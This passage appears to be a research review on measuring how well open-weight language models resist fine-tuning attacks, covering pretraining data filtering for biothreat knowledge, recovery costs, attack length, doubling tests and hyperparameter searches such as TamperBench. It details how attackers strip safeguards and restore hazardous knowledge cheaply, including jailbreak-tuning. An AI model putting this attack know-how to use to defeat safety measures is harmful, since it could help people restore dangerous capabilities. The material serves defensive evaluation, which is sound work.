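RepNoise and TAR are meant to suppress something the model has already learned. O'Brien and colleagues instead tried to keep models from learning it, by removing documents related to biological threats from the training data. They then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. An attacker who gets such a model has to teach it the subject, which should take longer than recovering suppressed knowledge.

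The filter treats a document as suspect if it contains at least two of 6,178 technical terms that a language model extracted from biology papers. The strong version drops every suspect document, about 8% of the main training set. The weak version does the same for the first 500 billion tokens. For the last 50 billion, it passes suspect documents to a trained classifier and drops only those that the classifier also flags, about 5% of the documents at that stage. Filtering used less than 1% of the compute needed for training, and the team saw no loss of general ability.

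They measured biological knowledge with WMDP, which they found fairly easy to game. Three other language models all answered 405 of its biology questions correctly from the options alone. On the remaining 868 questions, the unfiltered model scored 43.2%, the strongly filtered one 34.7% and the weakly filtered one 33.9%. Guessing would score 25%. In a harder format, where the model rates each answer without seeing the others, the unfiltered model scored 36.3% and the filtered ones scored about the same as guessing.

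These gaps are small. The team stopped at 550 billion tokens because of cost, and the unfiltered model knew less biology than most open models of its size. So the experiment gives little evidence about how hard it would be to bring a filtered model up to the level of a strong one.

The team attacked each model by training it for two passes over 24,453 scientific documents about the filtered subjects. They did two runs with full fine-tuning and two with LoRA. For comparison, they ran the same attack against circuit breaking and a variant of it strengthened with adversarial training. Circuit breaking is a defence applied after training that pushes the model's activations on hazardous text away from their original direction.

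The filtered models resisted attack for more than ten times as long as these defences. They did worse in only one comparison, which involved an attack on the activations, with multiple-choice questions. Circuit breaking also failed quickly when the team fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. However, the plots show the mean of the four attack runs. The most successful run would have been more informative for a claim about the worst case.

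The two papers describe the result of a 10,000-step attack differently. O'Brien and colleagues say that their models resist up to 10,000 steps, so the safeguard survived a $42 attack and recovery would cost some unknown larger amount. Maiwald and colleagues say that 10,000 steps are needed to recover the lost performance, which would make the recovery cost roughly $42. Either way, nobody has shown that the safeguard survives a more expensive run. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps "is not a very large amount", since anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run a few thousand more for very little extra.

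It was still longer than earlier tests. An appendix lists the largest attacks in ten previous studies, including those by Tamirisa and colleagues and Qi and colleagues; Łucki and colleagues (2024), *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*; Deeb and Roger (2024), *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*; and Che and colleagues (2025), *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. Multiplying the highest step count by the largest batch size gives only an upper limit on the examples processed, because the two maxima may come from different runs.

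| Study | Most steps | Largest batch | Examples processed, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Che and colleagues | 16 | 64 | 1,024 |
| Łucki and colleagues | 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 |
| Deeb and Roger | 1,570 | 4 | 6,280 |
| Tamirisa and colleagues | 500 | 128 | 64,000 |
| Qi and colleagues | 1,000 | 64 | 64,000 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 10,000 | 16 | 160,000 |

The other five studies ran between 8 and 1,470 steps. Deep Ignorance ran 20 times as many steps as Tamirisa and colleagues, but may have processed only 2.5 times as many examples. Łucki and colleagues ran the second-highest number of steps, six times as many as Tamirisa and colleagues, but processed less than a twentieth as many examples. Even the comparison by examples is rough, because the appendix doesn't give their length.

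### The cost of full recovery

Deep Ignorance fixed the length of the attack and tested whether the safeguard survived. Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, measured how much training it takes to undo a filter completely. They used protein language models, which learn to fill in hidden amino acids in a protein's sequence. Such models help biologists design proteins, but a model that performs well on viruses could also help someone design a more dangerous virus.

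The team trained ESM-2-type models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on about 315 billion tokens each. They trained some on all the data and others on a version without viral proteins. The strictest filter also removed close relatives of viral proteins, for a total of 4.8% of the sequences. The attack was full fine-tuning on the 434,907 viral sequences that the filter had removed, for up to 1.31 billion tokens.

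They count a model as recovered once it performs as well on viral proteins as an unfiltered model of the same size. This comparison requires an unfiltered version of the model, which outside researchers rarely have. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Weight Genome Language Model Safeguards*, fine-tuned the genome model Evo 2 on viral genomes that its developers had excluded from training, and improved some of its dual-use abilities. But nobody has trained Evo 2 without the filter, so it is unknown how much of the lost ability came back.

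The table gives the recovery costs for the strictest filter on two tasks. The dollar figures use the same $3.30 per exaFLOP as before.

| Parameters | Filling in hidden amino acids | Predicting the effects of mutations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | Under 0.04 exaFLOPs (under $0.15) | Under 0.15 exaFLOPs (under $0.50) |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 exaFLOPs ($1.00–$1.50) | Under 0.15 exaFLOPs (under $0.50) |
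| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 exaFLOPs ($14–$15) | 0.6–1.2 exaFLOPs ($2–$4) |
| 3 billion | 14–24 exaFLOPs ($47–$79) | 4.8–7.1 exaFLOPs ($16–$23) |

Each compute figure is an interval because the team didn't test the model after every step. The team usually tested every 500 steps, so it knows the last test at which the model was still behind its twin and the first at which it had caught up. For hidden amino acids at 3 billion parameters, it tested only after 500, 1,500, 3,000 and 5,000 steps. That interval is so wide because the compute figures imply that the model caught up between the last two tests.

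The team trained each model only once, so these intervals are not margins of error and don't measure how much the result would vary if the experiment were repeated. They also cover only one fine-tuning recipe. A better recipe might cost less than the lower end, so the safest reading of the last row is that $79 was enough.

For a claim about biological weapons, even $79 is probably too high an estimate of the attack's cost. The costs for hidden amino acids are for a group of unclassified viruses and viruses that infect bacteria, which took the longest to recover. At 650 million parameters, proteins from pathogens on official biosecurity lists took 1.2–1.7 exaFLOPs to recover, or about $4 to $6. Proteins from influenza A and from other viruses that infect humans had recovered by the first test, so their cost was $2 or less. An average over all viruses would not have shown these differences,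 so a study should measure recovery on the material relevant to the harm.

The attack did little damage to performance on non-viral proteins. At 650 million parameters, it raised the loss on them by 0.011 to 0.026, while closing a gap of 0.36 to 0.44 on viral proteins.

### Do larger models cost more to attack?

If recovery cost rises quickly with model size, filtering could become a serious obstacle for large models even though it is a weak one for small models. Maiwald and colleagues think this is plausible. They found that the cost rose with each increase in size they could measure, from about $1 at 150 million parameters to at least $47 at 3 billion.

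Part of that increase is unrelated to the filter, because larger models need more compute to train on the same text. Each token takes 4.1 times as much compute on the 3-billion-parameter model as on the 650-million-parameter one. Dividing the larger model's 14–24 exaFLOPs by 4.1 gives 3.4–5.9, a range that includes the smaller model's 4.1–4.6. The larger model may therefore have needed no more tokens than the smaller one. But the number of tokens clearly rose between 150 million and 650 million parameters, from 1,000–1,500 steps' worth to 3,500–4,000. The team had expected larger models to need fewer tokens. Larger models did learn faster per step, but filtering had also left them further behind their unfiltered counterparts.

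Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, report an apparently opposite trend, with larger models needing a smaller share of their original training compute to recover removed knowledge. They removed medical knowledge from models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters by filtering individual medical words and phrases, or in some models whole documents, out of the training data. The attack budget was however much fine-tuning on medical papers each model needed to match its unfiltered counterpart, at the learning rate that got there in the fewest steps.

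Maiwald and colleagues note that this contradicts their own finding, but I think much of the conflict comes from the teams' different denominators. Maiwald's team trained every model on the same amount of data, so the share rises whenever the number of recovery tokens rises. Rathi and Radford gave larger models proportionally more data. Their largest model has about 30 times as many parameters as their smallest, so it was also trained on about 30 times as many tokens and used roughly 900 times the compute. If the number of tokens needed for recovery grew tenfold over that range, the share would fall by two thirds while the compute the attacker needs grew 300-fold. The attacker has to supply all of that compute, so a study should report the absolute amount and give the share only as an extra.

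Rathi and Radford also compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method similar to the first stage of TAR. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing the best form of filtering took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, but undoing the removal of whole documents took only 1.5 times as many. The paper also reports a 7,000-fold slowdown, which means that the filtered model predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the compute. Reading this figure as the factor by which filtering raises the budget an attacker needs would badly overrate the defence.

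*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tested a different method on models of up to 5 billion parameters. The method gives each sensitive subject its own small module inside the network. Text on that subject always updates the module but updates the shared weights only some of the time, and the developer can delete the module before release. This removed knowledge about as well as filtering did, and both methods resisted fine-tuning better as the models grew.

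But the attack used 512 examples, about half a million tokens, regardless of model size. One pass over that data costs about five cents on the largest model. Roland and colleagues call their attacker a "limited adversary" and expect that much more data or compute would restore some of the knowledge even in filtered models.

A fixed attack also becomes relatively weaker as the training set grows. The 800-million-parameter model saw about 40 million tokens on each sensitive subject, so the attack supplied a little over 1% of what the filter had withheld. Since the data grew in proportion to model size, the figure would be around 20% for the smallest model and 0.2% for the largest. Roland and colleagues say they expected the attack to weaken for this reason. Their trend is real, but a developer can't tell from it whether full recovery takes a larger attack as models grow. They also trained the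 models of 2 billion parameters and above only once.

Such a small attack can still help find weak defences. On an 800-million-parameter model, it reversed most of the effect of MaxEnt, another unlearning method, for about a cent per pass. A defence that fails against this attack needs no further testing, but the test is so easy that passing it is only weak evidence of tamper resistance.

### Data, skill and failed attempts

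With $20,000 to spend on attacking a model the size of the one in Deep Ignorance, an attacker would run out of relevant text long before running out of money for GPUs. At $4 an hour, that budget pays for 5,000 hours on an H100, enough to train the model on 146 billion tokens. This is about 480 times as many tokens as in the longest attack Deep Ignorance ran. The documents used in the attack contain only about 150 million tokens, and repeating them a thousand times would probably achieve little.

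O'Brien and colleagues' main argument that filtering may be stronger than the compute cost of undoing it suggests is that the attacker also needs data. They cite a cost of more than $200,000 to produce the WMDP datasets and tests, and suggest that good training data could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require a lot of expert time. Hazardous material should be harder to assemble than a harmless substitute. If their estimate is right, a recovery cost of $42 leaves out nearly all of the attacker's expense.

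The argument seems sound for some attackers. Someone with no training in biology may not know which papers matter, and buying that judgement could cost far more than the GPUs. The argument also helps to explain what filtering achieves. Circuit breaking failed against ordinary Wikipedia text, which is free, whereas an attack on a filtered model has to start by teaching it the missing subject.

However, the $200,000 also paid for writing thousands of exam questions, which an attacker doesn't need. The documents are scientific papers, and researchers can apply for access to the collection. Maiwald and colleagues leave data out of their costs because most of the relevant protein sequences are public. An attacker pays for a dataset once and can then use it on every later model or publish it for others. A team that employs experts in the subject may already have the material. For these attackers,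 most of the remaining cost is compute and failed runs. How much of the missing material an attacker needs depends on what the attacker already knows and has.

Labour and failed attempts are easier to price. A simple total would be

$$\text{cost} = \text{data} + \text{hours of work} \times \text{wage} + \text{GPU-hours in all runs} \times \text{rental price}.$$

Suppose an attacker spends $10,000 on data, pays an engineer $100 an hour for 40 hours, and goes through 30 failed runs at $42 each before one works. The total is about $15,300, and the successful run accounts for 0.3% of it. With free data and an experienced attacker who needs two hours and three runs, the total falls to about $330. The successful run costs $42 in compute in both cases.

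Most studies could fill in this formula from their own records. The team would have to count every run, including abandoned ones, and log the hours its members spent on the attack. It should also report how experienced they were, since a specialist may do in two hours what would take a beginner a month.

Measuring how hard it is to obtain attack data requires a separate experiment, because researchers usually attack with the same documents that the developer used to build or test the defence, which they get for free. Researchers could ask someone who has never seen those documents to assemble a new set on a harmless stand-in subject, record the time and money this takes, and run the attack with the new set. If it works nearly as well as the original, the developer can't count on the expense of the original documents to keep attackers away. If it works much worse, the developer has some evidence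 that data is a barrier, at least until somebody publishes a better set.

Listing these items separately is more useful than adding them up, because readers can then adjust each one for the attacker they are worried about. For example, they can set the cost of data to almost nothing for a university biologist and raise it for a hobbyist.

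## How many training steps are enough?

Research teams usually fix the length of a test attack beforehand and report whether the safeguard survived. An attacker with a private copy of the weights can check the result and keep training. A study therefore needs a good reason for ending the attack when it does, and a way to record that a safeguard still worked at that point.

### What a surviving safeguard tells us

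Let $T$ be the first step at which the attacked model exceeds the harmfulness threshold $\phi$ while still meeting the capability condition. If a run ends at step $N$ with the safeguard intact, the team knows only that $T > N$. The safeguard might have failed at the next step, or never. Statisticians call such an observation right-censored. Similarly, a patient who is still alive at the end of a five-year medical trial has a survival time of more than five years, and recording it as exactly five would make the average too low.

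*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) follows this practice in an experiment limited to 500 steps, marking runs that didn't recover as censored. Other results are harder to interpret. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) lists how many steps it took to restore hazardous biology knowledge to defended versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At the lowest learning rate, the entries for RMU and TAR are both 510, which is probably the length of the run. By then, accuracy on the WMDP biology questions had climbed from 25.9% to 55.8% for RMU but only from 29.0% to 30.7% for TAR. The table therefore gives the same step count for a model that had nearly recovered and one that had hardly changed. With a learning rate five times as high, TAR took 126 steps to reach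 60.9%, so even a correct entry of ">510" would apply only to the lowest learning rate.

Averages can hide censored runs as well. In the same table, circuit breaking has a mean of 300 steps and a standard deviation of 181. Three runs would produce those figures if two recovered after about 195 steps and the third lasted the full 510. If so, the true mean is above 300 by an unknown amount. The median is safer when more than half the runs recover, because it doesn't depend on how long the others would have lasted.

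A long run can also be a weak test, because extra steps can't fully make up for a badly chosen attack. Hossain and colleagues relay an observation that papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside teams find that the best defences last only several hundred. The length of a successful run also doesn't show how much training the attack needed. O'Brien and colleagues note that their comparison of earlier studies lists full run lengths, so an attack that succeeded at step 20 of 1,000 would appear as 1,000.

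The number of steps an attacker needs can change even when the model's behavior doesn't. In their paper on information removal, Rosati and colleagues rescaled some of a small model's weights without changing its outputs, and the number of steps needed for recovery fell from 280 to 25. This was a single pair of runs, but it shows why a team shouldn't treat a high step count as a lasting obstacle.

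### The doubling test

Years earlier, researchers who study adversarial examples faced the same problem of deciding when to stop an attack. An adversarial example is an input, such as a photograph, altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. The attacker usually finds the alteration through many small adjustments, called iterations, and stopping the test too early makes a weak defence look strong.

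Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, recommend plotting the attack's success against the number of iterations. The curve should level off, so that doubling the iterations does not raise success further. They argue that hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 iterations but not 1,000. Attacks with full access to the model generally converge within 100 or 1,000 iterations on common image datasets, but at least one case took a million.

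The test carries over to fine-tuning. Let $G(N)$ be the highest harmfulness score at any checkpoint of an $N$-step attack, counting only checkpoints that meet the capability condition. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model partway through training. The attack passes the doubling test if

$$G(2N) - G(N) \le \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is a small tolerance, at least as large as the noise in the harmfulness score.

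However, a plateau is weaker evidence that an attack has run for enough steps here than it is for image attacks. An image attacker can usually change each pixel only by a limited amount, so extra iterations search the same small region more thoroughly. Someone who fine-tunes a model has no such limit, and each extra step can move the weights further from where they started, so a curve that has been flat for 1,000 steps may still rise later.

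The learning-rate schedule can also produce a false plateau. Many training programs raise the learning rate during a short warm-up and then lower it almost to zero by the end. Harmfulness may level off only because the weights have almost stopped changing. To double an $N$-step attack, a team should run it again with the schedule stretched over $2N$ steps, rather than just compare the middle and end of one run.

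Doubling the steps on a fixed dataset also doubles how often the model sees each example. If more data is available, the team should try doubling the number of distinct examples too. Carlini and colleagues warn that their checklist, which includes the doubling test, is neither necessary nor sufficient for a sound evaluation.

### Seventy-two attacks that kept going

In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to defences against fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues had already broken RepNoise and TAR by varying details such as the random seed and the training data. Zloczower's team varied only how long the attacker trained.

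They applied six defences to each of four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama-2, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Zephyr. The attack was LoRA fine-tuning on 9,000 harmful questions and answers from BeaverTails. Each run made three passes over the data, or 3,375 steps with eight examples per step. They repeated the attack at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs on defended models. They also attacked the four undefended models as controls. A single run would cost at most about $2 in GPU time, based on the cost estimates used for Deep Ignorance.

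The team saved 21 checkpoints per run, close together at first and further apart later. At each one, the model answered 1,000 harmful questions that weren't in the training data. StrongREJECT, a language model trained to grade such answers, scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how useful it would be for the harmful request. The team measured capability as mean accuracy on four multiple-choice tests totaling 600 questions.

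All 72 defended models ended more harmful than they had been at release. Harmfulness rose by 0.372 on average, with individual rises from 0.022 to 0.520. In most runs, it rose during the first pass over the data, in the same range of training as for the undefended model, which means many of the defences didn't even delay the rise by much.

| Defence and model | Harmfulness at release | Harmfulness after the attack | Capability before and after |
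|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | 0.013 | 0.393 | 0.451 → 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | 0.028 | 0.521 | 0.574 → 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | Not stated | 0.241, after a peak of 0.363 | 0.455 → 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | Not stated | Never above 0.069 | 0.425 → 0.378 |

These results are for the highest learning rate, although VAA on Zephyr stayed below 0.069 at the other two as well. The attacker clearly succeeded in the Vaccine run, since the model became more harmful and more capable. The CTRAP run is less clear because capability fell by 13%. The final checkpoint would therefore fail the capability condition, which allows a 10% drop, though an earlier one might meet it. VAA on Qwen3 lost 44% of its capability and ended close to the 25% that guessing gives on four-option questions, which makes the model of little use to anyone.

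Harmfulness stayed low throughout the attack only for VAA on Zephyr. Some of that low score may reflect lost competence rather than resistance to the attack, because the model's capability before the attack was already 36% below that of undefended Zephyr. The run also ended at step 3,375, and Zloczower and colleagues say they can't tell whether the defence would survive a longer attack.

A model counts as "more harmful than at release" whether its harmfulness score rises by only 0.022 or it returns completely to the undefended model's behaviour. Many defended models also start with scores close to zero, partly because the team chose the settings of four defences with harmfulness in mind, so their scores can rise but can hardly fall. A defence is fully broken only if the attacked model remains useful and becomes about as harmful as an undefended model after the same attack.

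Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate meets the harmfulness part of that standard. The six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended control finished at 0.528. A score of 0.52 is therefore about the highest this attack produces in any version of the model, perhaps because the training answers aren't especially detailed. Without the control, that score might look like partial protection, because the scale goes up to 1.

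Each run used only one seed, and the attack used a single dataset and objective, so a better attacker might do more damage. But the team built the defended models itself, and its version of SAM-unlearning, which it adapted from removing biology knowledge to preserving refusals, may be weaker than the original. The team also used the same capability questions to select some of the defences and to judge them. Still, 72 rises out of 72 make it hard to believe that surviving a short attack usually predicts surviving a longer one.

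### Why might longer training work?

Zloczower and colleagues reviewed fifteen defences and argue that each is based on a limited view of the attacker. They sort the defences' training losses into four templates.

| Template | What the developer trains for | Example | Where the protection may stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded perturbation | Refusals survive small disturbances to the weights or activations | Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning | The attack moves the model further than the disturbances did |
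| Removed information | Activations on harmful text carry little useful structure | RepNoise | Further training builds useful structure again |
| Simulated attack | The model behaves as intended after a rehearsed attack | Booster, CTRAP, TAR | The real attack is longer or different |
| Coupling | Learning harmful behaviour damages general ability | SDD | Further training undoes the link |

The experiments covered every template except removed information. In all four of the tested templates, the protective training ends at release, and nothing stops the attacker from undoing its effects.

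The simulated-attack template shows the problem most directly. Its loss has the form

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda\, R(\theta'_K), \qquad \theta'_K = \text{SimAttack}_K(\theta).$$

The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$ keeps the released model safe and useful. $\text{SimAttack}_K$ fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for $K$ steps, and $R$ is large if the resulting weights $\theta'_K$ behave in a way the developer wants to prevent. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$ and $R$. Booster uses $K=1$ and penalises the model if one harmful step makes harmful answers much more likely. CTRAP also uses $K=1$, but trains the model to output a fixed error token in ordinary conversations after that step, so that harmful training ruins the model. TAR uses $K=64$ and, according to *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses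 are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026), draws its simulated attacks from a set of training adversaries.

This loss does not depend directly on what happens after step $K$. If a study tests the defence for $N \le K$ steps with a similar attack, it mostly checks that the developer's training worked. If $N$ is larger than $K$, it checks whether the protection lasts beyond step $K$, but only up to step $N$. TAR's developers first reported test attacks of up to 5,000 steps, about 78 times its horizon. They later revised the step count, and O'Brien and colleagues list a maximum of 500, about eight times the horizon. Zloczower's runs were 3,375 times as long as the rehearsals for Booster and CTRAP. These ratios are rough, because a step at a higher learning rate moves the weights further. A study should report $K$, $N$ and the learning rates.

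Work on adversarial examples supports the same caution. Carlini and colleagues warn against testing a defence only with the attack used to train it. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They add that a model won't resist stronger attacks if the attack used to train it often fails to find adversarial examples.

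The developer could rehearse longer attacks, but the number of training steps grows quickly. TAR rehearses 64 attack steps in each of 750 rounds, for a total of 48,000. Rehearsing 5,000 steps in every round would take 3.75 million. An attacker who goes from 64 steps to 5,000 runs the extra 4,936 steps once per attempt, whereas the developer would have to run them 750 times.

This account is plausible, but the experiments don't establish it, because Zloczower and colleagues didn't vary $K$ or measure when the weights left the protected region. Harmfulness also rises when an undefended model trains on harmful answers, so a rise in the defended models would fit many explanations. A more direct test would be to build the same defence with $K$ set to 1, 8, 64 and 512 and attack each version in the same way. If recovery took longer as $K$ grew, that would be good evidence that the rehearsal's length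 matters; otherwise, the cause would probably be something else.

### Measuring the whole attack

A score taken only at the end of an attack doesn't show when the safeguard failed. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, give the example of one model that stays safe for 400 steps and another that fails at step 50. Both models may be in the same state when the attack ends.

TamperTest, their software framework, checks the model every 100 steps during a 500-step attack. Safety is one minus accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, and capability is mean accuracy on three general tests. The framework multiplies the two at each check and averages the product over the run:

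$$\text{TRI} = \frac{1}{T_{\text{end}}} \int_0^{T_{\text{end}}} \text{Safety}(t) \times \text{Capability}(t)\; dt.$$

The paper's formula for this "tamper resistance integral" omits the division by the run length $T_{\text{end}}$, but the published scores, all below 0.36, make sense only with that division. Multiplying safety by capability at each check prevents a model from scoring well by being safe at one time and capable at another.

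The measure reflected the damage that TAR does. The TAR model's high average safety of 0.917 implies 8% accuracy on questions where guessing gives 25%, so the model probably often failed to give a valid answer. Its average capability was 0.144, and it came last of eleven models.

The rest of the ranking is less convincing. Llama 3 8B with latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activations during training, scored 0.321, and undefended Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.316. Dahlgren and Muhamed conclude that the defended model did better, but the two models have different starting weights, so the undefended one isn't a proper control. The 0.005 gap is also much smaller than the 0.022 change in the undefended model's score when they halved the batch size. The top score went to Phi-3-Mini, which has no special defence against tampering. TRI gives high scores to any model that combines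 general ability with poor biology scores, whether or not it resists training.

Checking every 100 steps also can't distinguish failure at step 50 from failure at step 99. With 100 questions per test, the standard error of a single accuracy score is about 5 percentage points, so some of the temporary recoveries that Dahlgren and Muhamed report may be noise.

With TamperTest's batch size and text length, an attacker who needs 400 steps rather than 50 to break an 8-billion-parameter model spends less than a dollar more. A defence that multiplies the required training by eight could still be valuable if the same ratio held for an attack that costs $10,000, but a 500-step test can't show that it does. The full curve of harmfulness and capability is more informative than any average, and the step at which the model first crosses $\phi$ is the most useful single number to report beside it.

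### When to stop

In the following invented example, a team attacks defended models X and Y and an undefended control. Every row after the first comes from a separate attack of the length shown, with its own learning-rate schedule. The scores are values of $G(N)$, so every scored model meets the capability condition. The threshold $\phi$ is 0.5 and the tolerance $\delta$ is 0.02.

| Steps | Undefended control | X | Y |
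|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (release) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 125 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 250 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| 500 | 0.58 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| 2,000 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 4,000 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| 8,000 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.25 |

A team that stopped at 1,000 steps would prefer X, because its score at that point is only a quarter of Y's. Both models would also pass the doubling test, since going from 500 to 1,000 steps raised X's score by 0.01 and Y's by 0.02. But X crosses the threshold between 2,000 and 4,000 steps and ends almost level with the control, while Y never comes close to the threshold.

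Even when harmfulness is averaged over the curve, the ranking of X and Y depends on where the team stopped. Up to step 1,000, the mean harmfulness is 0.05 for X and 0.19 for Y. Up to step 4,000, the two are almost equal, at 0.24 and 0.23, and up to step 8,000, they are 0.41 and 0.24.

X shows why a plateau close to the release score deserves suspicion. The attack may simply not have started to work yet, and any number of small doublings at the beginning would look equally flat. The control provides a rough timescale. It passes the doubling test at 500 steps, so a team could refuse to accept any plateau before eight times that length. Under that rule, the team may stop an attack when one of three things happens:

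1. **Recovery.** The defended model comes within $\delta$ of the control's plateau while meeting the capability condition. The team records the interval in which it crossed $\phi$.
2. **Plateau.** Two successive doublings each raise $G$ by no more than $\delta$, and the longest run is at least eight times as long as the control needed to level off. The team records the plateau's height and the longest run.
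3. **Resource ceiling.** The attack has used the whole budget that the claim allows. If the model hasn't crossed $\phi$, the team records $T > N$.

Training on Y stops at 4,000 steps, with a plateau at 0.25. Training on X continues to 8,000 steps and stops because X has recovered. The results at 4,000 steps were already enough to refute a claim that X stays below $\phi$, but the run to 8,000 steps shows that the defence provides almost no protection against an attacker who keeps training.

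The team should set the ceiling, the tolerance and the factor of eight before it sees any results, so that it can't stop whenever the curve looks good. The factor is a judgement, and a defence that held for 10,000 steps before collapsing would still pass. A team that worries about this can choose a larger factor, and the extra compute is predictable. Each run is twice as long as the one before, so all the runs together take less than twice as many steps as the longest one.

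For small models, $20,000 is more than enough to train on any likely dataset, so the number of steps will usually depend on when the attack plateaus. For very large models, the money may run out before the plateau. If a team can't afford to test up to the limit it claims, it should claim only what it tested.

This works only if the control becomes harmful. Carlini and colleagues recommend attacking a similar model without the defence, because an attack that fails there is probably faulty. For a safeguard based on missing knowledge, the unfiltered model that Maiwald and colleagues used for comparison can serve as the control.

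Before crediting the defence for Y's plateau, the team should also read a sample of the answers behind the score of 0.25. If most are refusals, the safeguard is still working against this attack. If most are vague or incorrect attempts to answer, the attack has removed the refusals, and Y is now a less competent model that an attacker might improve with different training data.

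## How many attack settings must be searched?

An attack run, however long, tests only one combination of learning rate, schedule, dataset, batch size and method (such as LoRA). In the formal claim, each combination is one member of the set $\mathcal{A}$, and the claim concerns the member that is worst for the defender. If a run levels off at a low score, the same run with three times the learning rate may still succeed, and a real attacker would try both.

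### Small changes that reversed a result

Qi and colleagues took an attack from the TAR developers' own tests and ran it five times. The results varied widely, and some runs failed. When they changed only the learning-rate schedule, the attack consistently recovered most of the model's hazardous biology knowledge. A team that had run the original attack once could easily have reported that the defence worked.

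Even the training software can matter. Qi and colleagues repeated the attack on RepNoise with the same data and learning rates, but swapped the developers' training program for a widely used one from Hugging Face. The attack became more reliable, and the defended model ended up about as harmful as the undefended one. The original test of RepNoise also covered a narrow range of learning rates, with the highest less than three times the lowest.

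A long list of attack settings can still be narrow. Of TAR's 28 original test attacks, 20 used the same dataset and varied settings such as learning rate, schedule and batch size. Only two used LoRA, which broke the safeguard. Tamirisa and colleagues noted that the defence's strength varied with LoRA-style methods and with some learning rates not used in its training.

Some attack choices, such as the order of the training data, aren't numerical settings. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tests attacks that combine 1,600 steps of training on school mathematics with 400 steps on harmful examples, once with the mathematics first and once with it last. Nobody can try every such variation, so a study needs a systematic way to search the most important ones.

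### What TamperBench found

In February 2026, Hossain and colleagues published TamperBench, which searches over attack settings instead of using a single one. They tested nine attacks on 21 models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five with a published defence. Two attacks fine-tune on harmless text to imitate accidental damage, and six fine-tune on harmful examples. Three of those six are forms of jailbreak-tuning, which adds to every training example the kind of prompt people use to stop a model from refusing. The ninth attack alters the model's internal representation of the prompt without changing the weights.

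For each pair of model and attack, a program called Optuna ran 40 trials. In each trial, it ran the attack with one setting and measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT and capability with MMLU-Pro. It used the results so far to choose the next setting, favoring those it predicted would be more harmful. After the 40 trials, the team discarded every trial in which the model lost more than 10% of its MMLU-Pro accuracy and kept the most harmful of the rest. The attack on internal representations takes seven to eight times as much computation as a fine-tuning attack, so the team ran it with one fixed setting. The search over the other eight attacks totaled 6,720 trials.

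Every model's worst-case score exceeded 0.74, and the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90. One form of jailbreak-tuning was the most harmful attack on 14 of the 21 models. Its mean score was 0.84, only slightly more than ordinary full fine-tuning at 0.82 and LoRA at 0.81. But a study that used only this attack would have missed the worst case for the other seven models.

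The five defended models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with weights released by the defences' developers. CRL, which trains the model to group its representations of harmful prompts together, had a worst case of 0.87, compared with 0.88 for the undefended model. It helped against accidental damage, lowering the average after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26. Lost competence doesn't explain all of TAR's 0.12 improvement in the worst case, because the TAR model still refused an average of 38% of harmful requests after the malicious attacks, compared with 10% for the undefended model.

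How well TAR appears to work also depends on the grader. When the team scored the answers with a small model trained to grade them, instead of a general-purpose model following a rubric, TAR averaged 0.41 over the malicious attacks and the undefended model averaged 0.76.

The team also built seven defences itself and applied each to three models. Four of the defences (Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD) left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended level on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR reduced average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. CTRL and T-Vaccine cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro accuracy from about 0.4 to below 0.1, but average harmfulness after the attacks was still at least 0.70.

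CTRL had looked much better in a simpler test, which Hossain and colleagues ran to check that their version worked. In that test, a single LoRA attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, CTRL lowered the harmfulness score from 0.58 to 0.37. The comparison isn't exact, because the search used slightly older Llama models, but CTRL would have looked like a promising defence if they had reported only the LoRA result.

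These results are stronger evidence against the particular defences tested than against defending models in general. The team mostly used the settings recommended in the original papers, which may not suit other models. It also found no evidence that RSN-Tune worked, either in the team's own version or with the original code. Ordinary fine-tuning on CTRL's training data caused a collapse in capability similar to CTRL's, so the damage came at least partly from the data.

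### Looser limits and larger models

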